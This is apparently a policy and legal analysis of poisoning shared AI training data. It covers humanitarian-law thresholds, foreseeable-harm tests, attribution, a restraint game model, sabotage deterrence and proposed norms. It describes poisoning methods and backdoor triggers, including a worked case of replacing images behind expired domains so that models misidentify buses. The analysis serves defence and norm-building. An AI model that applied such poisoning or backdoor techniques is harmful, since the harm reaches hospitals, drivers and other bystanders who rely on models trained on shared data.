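In an armed conflict, three principles provide most of civilians' legal protection from attacks. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and bind all states as customary law.

Distinction requires armed forces to direct their operations only at military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners to verify their targets, choose methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack they expect to be disproportionate. The Protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires.

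The wording of that ban closely fits poison in a shared dataset, but the ban applies only to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The same limit applies to the proportionality rule and most of the precautions. In operations that fall short of an attack, parties must still follow the rule of distinction and take constant care to spare civilians.

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the meaning of "attack" in their statements on cyber operations. Six require physical harm or something close to it, 12 would include at least some operations that do no physical damage, and six have not taken a position. Rain Liivoja, an Australian law professor, describes a finer scale of opinions in Articles of War's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). The right-hand column of the table applies his scale to poison in shared data.

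| A cyber operation is an attack if it | Would poison in a shared dataset count? |
|---|---|
| can be expected to injure or kill people or damage physical objects | Only if the poisoner can expect a poisoned model to do this |
| disables a system so badly that physical parts need replacing | Probably not, because retraining a model replaces no hardware |
| disables a system, even without physical damage | Possibly, if the model can no longer do its job |
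| corrupts or destroys data | Probably, if it alters existing files, but less clearly if it adds false pages |

Ukraine's defence ministry has adopted the first two readings together, as its head of international law, Inna Zavorotko, explains in *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (Articles of War, 2026). *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* (2026), by Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's academy, also finds no well-established criteria for an "attack". Liivoja considers broad treaty reform unrealistic for now.

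### Is data an "object"?

The last row of the table also depends on whether data counts as an object, because humanitarian law protects civilian objects. Lawyers disagree about this, and only 11 states have expressed a view, by Biggio and Kastelic's count. Seven would treat data as an object, two would not, and two want further study. Israel, one of the two that would not, reasons that an object has to be visible and tangible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that this view would leave medical records, bank accounts and other essential civilian data unprotected. The ICRC again urged states to protect civilian data at the UN in July 2026, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

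Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference between the narrow and broad readings of "attack" and "object" with malware that wipes the files in a military and a civilian data centre without physical damage. The attacker has no duty to weigh the loss of civilian records against the military gain under the narrow readings, but does under the broad ones. Malware that spread uncontrollably through military and civilian files would also be indiscriminate under the broad readings.

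Poisoning is a harder case than wiping, because adding a false page to the web leaves the true pages unchanged. One could argue that the false page still corrupts the dataset as a whole, as poison spoils a well without removing any water. None of the positions in the survey settles this.

The 2022 cyberattack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network shows how the law might treat harm to third countries. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, malware disabled modems on the network, which Ukrainian forces used. Nearly 9,000 customers of one French provider lost their internet access, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Ukrainian officials said the attack had no tactical effect on their forces, which had prepared alternatives. Zavorotko calls the operation a clear violation of the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

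As in the vaccine example, unprepared bystanders suffered harm, much of which the prepared target escaped. But the malware disabled equipment just as a ground invasion began, so it is much easier to classify as an attack than a set of false web pages.

Armed forces may have to decide such questions with little guidance. A 2023 US Army publication tells soldiers to "attack threat data, information, and networks", and treats manipulation as a useful effect. Yet *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024) points out that only 15 of the more than 1,200 pages in the US Defense Department's legal manual are about cyber operations.

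### Kwik's foreseeable harm test

If poisoned training data leads an army's AI system to fire on a bus, two parties could be responsible for the attack. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) calls the side that uses the system the deployer and the side that tampers with it the adversary. By default the deployer is the attacker, just as an army remains responsible for a bomb that misses because of an enemy trick. Kwik argues that the attacker's duties should pass to the adversary if the adversary could reasonably foresee that its tampering would cause death, injury or damage.

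This goes further than the Oslo Manual, a set of rules legal experts drew up in 2020. Under the manual, the duties pass to an adversary that intends to make a system strike indiscriminately, but not to one that only foresees that result. Kwik objects that even a careful deployer often can't detect tampering before it takes effect. If the duties stayed with the deployer, nobody who knew of the danger would have to protect civilians from it.

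He then applies the test to the adversary's possible aims.

| Aim of the tampering | Is it an attack by the adversary? |
|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Make it waste its fire on anything at all | If the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduce its accuracy in general | If the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it overlook the adversary's forces | Usually not |

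Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely than other tampering to pass the test, because so much time separates the act from the harm. Suppose an adversary makes a weapon system more likely to fire, a month before the deployer plans to use it. The adversary doesn't know where the system will operate or how many civilians will be nearby, so Kwik doubts that the adversary could meaningfully assess proportionality. Backdoors are the most likely to pass, since the adversary can choose when and where to use the trigger.

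With shared data, this could mean that an attacker with less control over the damage has fewer obligations. An attacker who plants a precise backdoor and triggers it beside an enemy column must consider the civilians nearby. One who scatters errors through a public dataset, without knowing which systems will learn them, may not have that duty because no particular harm was foreseeable. Kwik notes that the duty of constant care still applies below the threshold of an attack, but that duty is vaguer and doesn't require weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

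Whether poisoning a dataset counts as an attack depends largely on how specific the foresight of harm has to be. A planner who knows that hospitals use models trained on a dataset can foresee harm to some hospital without knowing which one. If that is enough, poisoning a widely used dataset during a war could easily count as an attack. Kwik's analysis concerns destructive military systems, so it doesn't settle the question for civilian systems that share their data.

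In any case, the deployer must still monitor its systems and step in if they endanger civilians. An army that carelessly trains on unchecked public data is easier to blame than one that took reasonable care but missed a sophisticated backdoor.

### White's gap before the war

In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues that lawyers concentrate on the wrong period. He thinks humanitarian law deals fairly well with poisoning once fighting has begun, and that the main gap is earlier. States have most reason to poison data before a war, when humanitarian law doesn't yet apply. Harm that appears during a later war doesn't bring the earlier act under that law. Conti's proposed operations, for instance, would target countries the United States is not at war with.

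White also considers human rights law. It may restrict poisoning that foreseeably affects civilian systems, but it has limited force outside a state's own territory and focuses on harm to individuals.

Kwik is right about the timing, but the wartime rules look less adequate than he suggests. States disagree about what counts as an attack and whether data is an object, and much wartime poisoning would fail his test.

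To fill this gap, White turns to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. The clause provides that where no treaty applies, people are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. White would ask whether corrupting data in ways that foreseeably undermine civilian systems is compatible with those principles, rather than whether a dataset is an object. He would consider how foreseeable the harm is, how essential the affected systems are, and whether anyone can control or reverse the effects. Poisoning a dataset that hospitals depend on would be hard to defend by those standards.

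White acknowledges the standard objection that the clause belongs to the law of war and has no force in peacetime. He responds that its text refers to cases that existing rules don't cover, without mentioning war, and that the International Court of Justice used it when reasoning about nuclear weapons. These points are weak support for extending the clause to peacetime, because the treaties that contain it are about war and the court was discussing the law of war when it cited it.

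Even if the clause did apply in peacetime, it wouldn't give planners definite rules on, for example, how much risk to a hospital is too much. White accepts this, and sees the clause as a reason for restraint and a way to show where the law falls short. A government could cite it when condemning a poisoning operation, but would struggle to win a case on it alone.

### A worked case

Suppose that Country A, while at peace, buys expired domains that appear in a public list of image links and replaces the pictures, so that models trained on the list misidentify buses. Two years later A is at war with Country B, and Country C is neutral. B's targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and B's army fires on it. In C, an ambulance service uses traffic cameras to judge how serious a crash is. Its software doesn't recognise an overturned bus, so too few ambulances go out and several passengers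 die.

A has probably broken none of the peacetime rules on the day it replaces the pictures. The swap has no effect comparable to that of force, and A has not coerced B or C. A bought the domains, so it didn't need to access anyone's system without permission. Humanitarian law doesn't apply because there is no war. If A had instead broken into a server that stored the dataset, the country hosting the server could have complained at once, at least under the French and African view of sovereignty.

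When B's army fires on the bus, B is the attacker and has to answer for whether it tested the system properly and did what it could to verify the target. Under Kwik's test, A's poisoning was probably too remote to count as A's own attack, because A couldn't know which system would learn the error or where B would use it. White's point about timing is a further obstacle, since A acted before the war. In war, A may lawfully weaken B's weapons, so spoiling the targeting system isn't a violation in itself.

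That changes if A planted a backdoor and now activates it, for example by displaying the trigger near a road that buses use. Displaying the trigger is a new act during the war, and A can foresee the result. A would then have the attacker's duties, including the duty to consider the passengers.

Humanitarian law offers C much less, because nobody attacked C and A poisoned the data before the war began. But peacetime law still applies between A and C. On the view that an act's effects determine whether it violates sovereignty, the deaths on C's territory could make A's two-year-old act a violation, and C could demand compensation. On Britain's view, C could not rely on sovereignty. C might also argue that deaths on this scale make the poisoning a use of force, but many steps separate the swapped picture from the late ambulance.

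The neutral country may therefore have a clearer claim against A than A's intended target does. A could prevent further deaths in C by warning the dataset's publisher, but B would then also learn what is wrong with its targeting system. The duty of constant care might require A to give the warning anyway. Kwik suggests that the duty continues even when tampering is not an attack, but nobody appears to have applied it to poisoned data left over from peacetime.

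### Proof and attribution

C may never get the evidence its claim needs. It would have to show that A was behind buying the domains, that the ambulance software learned from the replaced pictures, and that this caused the mistake. A can't escape responsibility by hiring contractors, but C still has to find the connection between them and A. Pictures behind old links often change for ordinary reasons, so the swap may not look suspicious.

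Causation is a problem even if C proves everything else, because clean software makes mistakes too. If poison only adds errors, the chance that it caused any one error is:

(p − q) ÷ p

Here p is the poisoned system's error rate and q is what that rate would have been without the poison. If the software misjudges 3% of crashes and would otherwise have misjudged 2%, there is a one in three chance that the poison caused a particular mistake. C could show that poisoning had caused deaths overall without being able to show that it killed these passengers. C's experts could retrain the software without the replaced pictures and test it on the same crash, but only if the developer shared its data and methods.

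C could also rely on due diligence, the expectation that a state won't knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. This would help if A blamed private activists. Most NATO members regard due diligence as binding, though Britain and the United States do not in cyberspace. C would still need evidence that A knew what the activists were doing.

If C can't establish that A broke the law, it has no sound basis for countermeasures. It could still expel diplomats or impose sanctions that are lawful whether or not A broke the law. C could also plead necessity, but only against a grave and imminent peril, which Kurosaki thinks would be hard to show while the poison is still hidden in a model.

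International law doesn't require a state to publish its evidence when it accuses another. When more than 20 governments publicly blamed Russia for the Viasat malware, they could examine a recognisable program, and they knew that the invasion of Ukraine had begun within hours of the attack. C would have only altered pictures of buses and a two-year-old record of who bought the domains.

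## Could a norm against poisoning shared data emerge?

Existing law leaves most peacetime poisoning of public data unregulated, so restraint would have to come largely from a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct. States have agreed on norms for computer attacks, but none mentions poisoned training data. A narrow norm protecting a few widely used datasets looks possible, but a general ban looks much less likely, mainly because governments disagree about which text counts as poison.

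### How norms form

*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) uses a definition from political science, in which norms are "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". A norm therefore needs a group it applies to, conduct it requires or forbids, a reason for calling that conduct right or wrong, and members who expect one another to comply. None of these is settled for poisoning. The group could be states, companies or everyone who publishes online. The reason for calling poisoning wrong could come from law, politics, professional standards or culture.

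Some norms grow out of habit. At a week-long meeting, people tend to return to the seats they chose on the first day, and by Friday everyone thinks of those seats as theirs. State conduct can also become normal if nobody challenges it. When the United States charged five Chinese army hackers in May 2014 with breaking into American companies, it wanted to stop commercial espionage by states from becoming accepted. Finnemore and Hollis think American silence about Stuxnet may have had a similar purpose, since taking credit could have encouraged attacks on the United States itself. A state that poisons data secretly also avoids setting a precedent, but other states can't object to poisoning they don't know about.

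Most norms that matter for regulation need someone to campaign for them. In the 1990s, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines persuaded governments that landmines, then routine defensive equipment, violated the laws of war because they can't be aimed, harm civilians as readily as soldiers and stay deadly for years. A campaign against poisoning shared data could make a similar case. In his Articles of War post, White writes that poisoning an armoured vehicle's petrol does little to civilians, whereas poisoned data rarely stays in one military system. But the campaign would lack images like the photographs of injured children that won the landmine campaign attention far beyond lawyers, because a patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong answer looks like any other patient.

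The landmine ban was also only a partial success. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack.

Governments can strengthen a norm even if they don't intend to follow it. In 2015 China promised the United States not to spy for commercial advantage, and experts soon disagreed about whether it had stopped. Finnemore and Hollis think even an insincere promise can matter, because critics can hold a government to it, as they did after the Soviet Union made human rights commitments in the Helsinki Accords. Supporters of a norm can also have different motives. Companies want people to report software flaws responsibly because it protects their profits, while governments want it for national security.

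Campaigners can also appeal to a government's wish to be well regarded, as Finnemore (2017) notes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*. That may work on a state that wants to lead international talks on AI, but it is unlikely to work on an anonymous activist. Finnemore and Hollis warn that campaigners may usually fail even with all these tools.

### Wording that states could borrow

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. The UN's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats several of them. Under one, a state should not carry out or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public.

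This would do little to protect the hospital in the vaccine example. The poisoner didn't intend to harm it, and the norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Peacetime poisoning often doesn't breach those obligations, and states have agreed that the norms don't seek to prohibit anything that international law allows. But they left each government free to decide which of its infrastructure is critical, so a government could designate a medical database that its hospitals' models depend on.

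Under another UN norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect supply chains and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". A backdoor is such a function, but the accompanying guidance is about suppliers and vendors of equipment, and a public web page has no vendor. States could close this gap by agreeing that an AI model's supply chain includes its training data. They came close in the 2025 report, which they adopted by consensus. Its section on threats records that states stressed the need to secure "the data used to train AI models".

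Interpreting an existing norm would probably be easier than adding a new one. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) recounts that an expert group failed to agree in 2017 and the UN then ran two separate processes. States agreed on a single permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, only in July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomes it but observes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to write norms.

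The forum's members were divided at its first substantive session in July 2026, according to a UN transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). China asked for new norms on AI and data security, including one against damaging or stealing key data from other countries' critical infrastructure. South Korea, Portugal and the Pacific Islands Forum wanted states to carry out the existing 11 norms first. Vanuatu described the task as "observance, not expansion". Brazil was open to doing both if everyone agreed. Cuba wanted binding rules because voluntary ones depend on political will, and Russia also pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the forum's specialist groups for 7 to 11 December 2026, and they could discuss training data under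 the supply chain norm without changing the list of norms.

Agreeing on wording doesn't guarantee that states will comply. Five months after the experts finished their list in 2015, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. Russia had a seat in the group, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Two proposals from outside government fit shared data better. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, made up largely of former officials and other experts, published eight norms in 2019, several of them addressed to private groups as well as states. One would bar anyone from damaging the internet's "public core", the shared routing, domain names, security certificates and cables. The same reasoning would protect shared data regardless of the attacker's target, but the norm itself covers only the internet's infrastructure and not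 its content.

The commission also opposed tampering with products and services during development if this could seriously weaken the stability of cyberspace. It didn't object to a state interfering with a few devices for espionage or a criminal investigation. By analogy, a similar norm would let a state poison one weapons laboratory's private data but not a corpus that thousands of developers use. The threshold is high, though, so one wrong vaccine temperature wouldn't reach it.

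In 2017 three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich, proposed a norm under which states would promise not to manipulate the data and algorithms of financial institutions, and to help one another stop such manipulation. The norm would not have covered spying, because it protected the accuracy of data and not its secrecy. According to later press reports, US officials had already shown some restraint in 2003, when they dropped a plan to attack Iraqi bank accounts because they feared that the damage would spread to other countries' banks. Finance ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, warned in March 2017 about malicious attacks on financial services, but they didn't adopt the proposed norm.

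Rivals depend on the same financial system, much as they depend on the same training data. But banks keep ledgers they can compare, while nobody keeps an authoritative record of what the web should contain. The financial case also shows that states with little stake in a shared system are likely to stay outside such a norm. North Korea has little stake in global finance, and US investigators blamed its hackers for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

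### Habits of restraint

Some defenses against AI crawlers are already designed to avoid harming others. In March 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, launched a tool called AI Labyrinth. It leads crawlers that ignore a site's instructions into a maze of generated pages, as the Nepenthes tarpit does. But Cloudflare fills the pages with true scientific facts unrelated to the site, to avoid adding to misinformation. The maze wastes the crawler owner's time and money without teaching anything false to models trained on its pages.

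Many researchers who publish tests for AI models put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in each file so that developers can find and remove the test questions before training. A model trained on the questions might memorise the answers and get a misleadingly high score. The string helps only if developers look for it. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a large set of tests marked in this way, had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake.

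Security researchers and protesters could mark deliberately faulty pages in the same way. A hostile state wouldn't, but if marking became normal, people would find it harder to pass off unmarked poison as an experiment or a joke. A few companies and research groups have these habits now, and neither habit began as a rule about poisoning.

### When would restraint pay?

A simple game theory model shows when two rival states would refrain from poisoning shared data. Each year, each state decides whether to poison public data that the other uses. If neither does, both score zero. A state that poisons gains b and lowers its rival's score by d. It also loses c, because its own hospitals and companies train on the same data. With probability q, the victim detects the poison and traces it to the other state. If that happens, both states poison every year from then on.

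The states care somewhat less about the future than the present. Each year's payoff counts δ times as much as the previous year's, so if δ is 0.9, next year's loss counts for 90% of the same loss today. Poisoning once brings b − c immediately, but with probability q it leads to b − c − d in every later year. Restraint is therefore the better choice if:

(b − c) + q × δ(b − c − d) ÷ (1 − δ) ≤ 0

This rearranges to:

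(b − c)/d ≤ δq/(1 − δ + δq)

The left side compares the poisoner's net gain with the harm it would suffer if its rival did the same. The right side grows as detection becomes more likely or the states become more patient. The table uses b = 10, d = 12 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance of being caught (q) | Limit set by the right side | Self-harm of 4 (left side 0.50) | Self-harm of 7 (left side 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
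| 100% | 0.90 | Restraint holds | Restraint holds |
| 5% | 0.31 | Restraint fails | Restraint holds |
| 1% | 0.08 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

If self-harm is 4, restraint requires at least an 11% chance of detection. If investigators can achieve only a 5% chance, greater self-harm can make up the difference. Collateral contamination at home therefore partly substitutes for the kind of verification used in arms control treaties.

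This supports Lohn's advice, in a paper for the think tank CSET, not to drive rivals off shared platforms. A rival that builds its own corpora has less to lose from poisoning everyone else's. Similarly, a more precise weapon, such as a backdoor that never activates at home, spares bystanders but also lowers c and removes a reason to hold back.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. A victim has to find the poison and prove who planted it, so if investigators found 30% of poisonings and traced 15% of those, q would be only 4.5%. The model also leaves out false alarms. In practice, a state might blame its rival for an activist's prank or a bad scan and end a restraint that both had kept. A milder response, such as suspending talks for a year, would let the restraint survive such mistakes but would deter poisoning less.

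The payoffs in this game exclude harm to third countries, so two states could find restraint unprofitable however many patients they hurt there. Harm may appear years after the poisoning, when different leaders are in office. Restraint is also never the only stable outcome, because once both states poison every year, neither gains by stopping alone.

### Warnings from China and the United States

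Restraint is more plausible if rivals believe they are vulnerable themselves, and China's government has indicated that it sees itself as vulnerable. In August 2025 its Ministry of State Security, which oversees intelligence and the secret police, published a warning about polluted training data. According to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), the ministry cited research in which training data containing 0.01% false text increased harmful outputs by 11.2%. It also warned that one model's false text could end up in the next model's training data, and that corrupted diagnostic software could cost lives.

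Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security in Beijing, told Zou that China is particularly exposed because Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets. The shortage pushes Chinese developers towards machine-translated and synthetic text. He wanted China to make malicious poisoning a crime and to hold developers and data providers liable for contamination caused by negligence.

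Chinese authorities warned about data poisoning again in April 2026, according to the headline of Global Times' *China's state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026). That month, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) recorded the exposure of a covert Chinese industry that plants false data and backdoors in models, and listed foreign interference among the risks.

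A US congressional commission on China heard a similar warning from Staheli (2026), who testified that an attacker could plant false posts on public platforms for AI developers to collect. Officials in both countries therefore have reason to see public data as a vulnerability for their own side.

This is still far from an agreement. The ministry proposed stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and data cleaning within China, but did not ask other states for a promise. Its tone has also become more hostile. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) reports that the minister, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and named two American models as signs of a growing cyber threat. A security service that fears poisoning may still want to keep the option of using it. China's request for data security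 norms at the UN is better evidence of interest in a deal, though China didn't specify whether the norms would cover poisoning.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some American strategists see sabotage of AI projects as stabilizing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects before that happened. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

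Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scale of escalation that starts with espionage, moves on to covert sabotage, and ends with open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Covert sabotage includes using insiders to tamper with training data and hackers to degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They want states to get better at such attacks, including poisoning, so that they don't have to resort to bombing. They add that training results are hard to predict even without interference, which helps hide sabotage.

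Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND criticised the theory, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warning that states might strike too early on poor intelligence. Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether victims could tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require attribution, because a state will hesitate to start a project that somebody is likely to wreck. They expect norms to "adapt to strategic realities" and become more tolerant of sabotage.

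In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25%. Delaney notes that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break existing norms but that cyberattacks are already normal. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. In the game above, such a state would have a high b and probably a low c.

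The theory conflicts with a norm against poisoning shared data less than it appears to. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop particular projects and spare ordinary consumer services. Poisoning the public web is a poor way to do that because it is slow, hard to target and likely to affect the saboteur's own models. A state could therefore promise to leave public corpora alone and still threaten a rival's private training runs.

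A promise to spare civilian models would be hard to keep, because sabotage of one training run can reach both military and consumer products if they share a pretrained model. A norm also requires that violations be detected, and covert sabotage is meant to stay hidden. Delaney points out that China could plant backdoors in American training runs or merely claim to have done so. A false claim about a public corpus would be even easier to make, and everyone who had trained on that corpus would have to worry.

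### Propaganda and deniability

Any rule against poisoning must distinguish poison from ordinary speech, and governments draw that line in different places. Zhang Xi's example of malicious poisoning was foreign models that produced separatist content about Tibet. Many people outside China would call such content political opinion, and might consider Chinese state media content to be poison.

A test based on purpose would count a propaganda article as poison only if its publisher meant to influence models, which nobody can check from the text. A test based on truth would require an international judge of truth. Democracies would reject this for fear of censorship, and authoritarian governments might like it because it would help them censor. A workable rule would be narrower. It could cover concealed tampering with somebody else's material, or fabricated facts on technical subjects such as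 drug doses, where states have little political reason to disagree. Either version would still permit most propaganda.

Deniability is just as serious a problem, because other states can't shame a violator they can't identify. Activists now produce poison openly, so a state could imitate their methods and let them take the blame. Some governments also distrust accusations. In the UN debate, Cuba complained of politically motivated false attributions used to justify hostile acts. A norm that depended on governments accusing one another would probably divide them along existing political lines, which is a reason to involve researchers and dataset publishers in finding and reporting poison.

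### Do activists have a right to poison?

Activists who poison data usually defend it as protest or as self-defence against scraping. Those who claim self-defence have a real grievance, because crawlers take text and pictures without permission, sometimes against a site's written instructions, and leave the site's owner to pay for the traffic. They argue that owners may publish whatever they like on their own sites, and that a company that takes it without asking is solely responsible for the consequences. Some artists add that lawsuits are slow and expensive, while poisoning makes scraping less attractive immediately.

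The argument for poisoning as a form of protest is that AI companies are too powerful for ordinary objections to affect them. Civil disobedience has often inconvenienced outsiders, as a strike or a blocked road does.

The main reply is that self-defence justifies force against an attacker, not against bystanders who use the attacker's products. A student with a downloaded dataset or a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot has taken nothing from the site's owner. The comparison with a strike is also weak, because people affected by a strike know about it and can make other plans. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage" in its August 2026 headline.

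Activists can answer that developers chose to train on unchecked material and to sell the resulting models to hospitals. That is a fair reason to blame the developers too, but it doesn't excuse someone who planted a falsehood knowing it might reach those models.

The self-defence argument fits some methods much better than others. Blocking a crawler harms no one else. A maze of true but useless facts mostly burdens the crawler's owner. Poisoned pages that robots.txt marks as off-limits should affect only developers whose crawlers ignore the file, and the people who use their models. Uploading faulty code to GitHub is very hard to describe as self-defence, because nobody has trespassed on the activist's site and ordinary programmers may copy the code. The subject of the poisoned data also matters, since a false drug dose could kill someone, while a picture of a dog that teaches a model to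 draw cats is a nuisance.

A norm could leave artists and website owners many ways to resist scraping. They would be expected to avoid false statements that could injure people and to keep poisoned data out of places where others share data in good faith.

### Three possible rules

The table compares three rules that governments or developers could try to write: a ban on all poisoning of public corpora, protection for a list of named datasets, and a duty to disclose poison and help remove it.

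| Rule | Clarity | Verification | Likely support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all poisoning | Low, because states disagree about what poison is | Very hard across the whole web | Broad in principle, weak once states define it |
| Protection for named datasets | High for lists of links, wikis and reference databases | Feasible where fixed copies and edit records exist | Moderate, since the promise is limited |
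| Duty to disclose and clean up | Moderate, because the duty needs a starting point | Hard before disclosure, easier afterwards | Weak for secret state operations, better for researchers and activists |

A general ban would cover every route, including pages that a state publishes on its own websites, and would be easy to explain to the public. But Finnemore and Hollis distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from principles, which only guide their judgement. Without an agreed definition of poison, a general ban would work as a principle. States could easily endorse it, as they have endorsed other norms, and critics could quote it later, but it probably wouldn't change what an intelligence service does.

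A norm protecting only named datasets would require less of states and could achieve more. It might read: "States will not alter, or knowingly help others to alter, the contents of the listed datasets in order to change how AI models behave." The list could start with Wikipedia's snapshots, major medical reference databases and, as Lohn suggested, datasets for self-driving cars. Publishers could keep fingerprints and dated copies so that investigators could establish what had changed and when, though proving who changed it would still be difficult.

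Attackers can also learn from a list of protected datasets what its authors value, and some states might treat everything else as an acceptable target. Common Crawl is a larger problem. A promise not to poison it would cover almost anything anyone publishes online, making the narrow rule as broad as a general ban, but leaving it out would exclude the source of most training text. A compromise would protect Common Crawl's stored files from tampering and, for new pages, forbid only fabricated technical facts that could foreseeably injure people.

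A duty to disclose has a precedent in the law on landmines. A 1996 protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons requires states to record where they lay mines and to clear them after the fighting ends. A state that poisoned training data could likewise record which pages contain the poison, and release that record once the poison had served its purpose or started to harm outsiders. Developers could then search their corpora for the exact text, which is much easier than looking for unknown poison. Removing the poison's effect from models already trained on it would still be difficult.

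States have reason to refuse a duty to disclose poisoning, since disclosure admits responsibility and helps the target. A neutral organisation could make the admission less of a problem by accepting reports without asking who planted the poison. The UN already has a directory of contacts through which governments can warn one another about computer incidents. But disclosure would still help the target, and there is no good answer to that while the operation matters to the state running it. The duty might therefore take hold first among security researchers, who are used to reporting flaws, and among activists who want to keep public sympathy.

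A rule based on a list of named datasets wouldn't stop the state in the vaccine example unless it also covered fabricated medical facts on new pages. A duty to disclose would help the hospital only after the state decided to comply, but it is the only one of the three rules through which the hospital's supplier would learn which text to remove.
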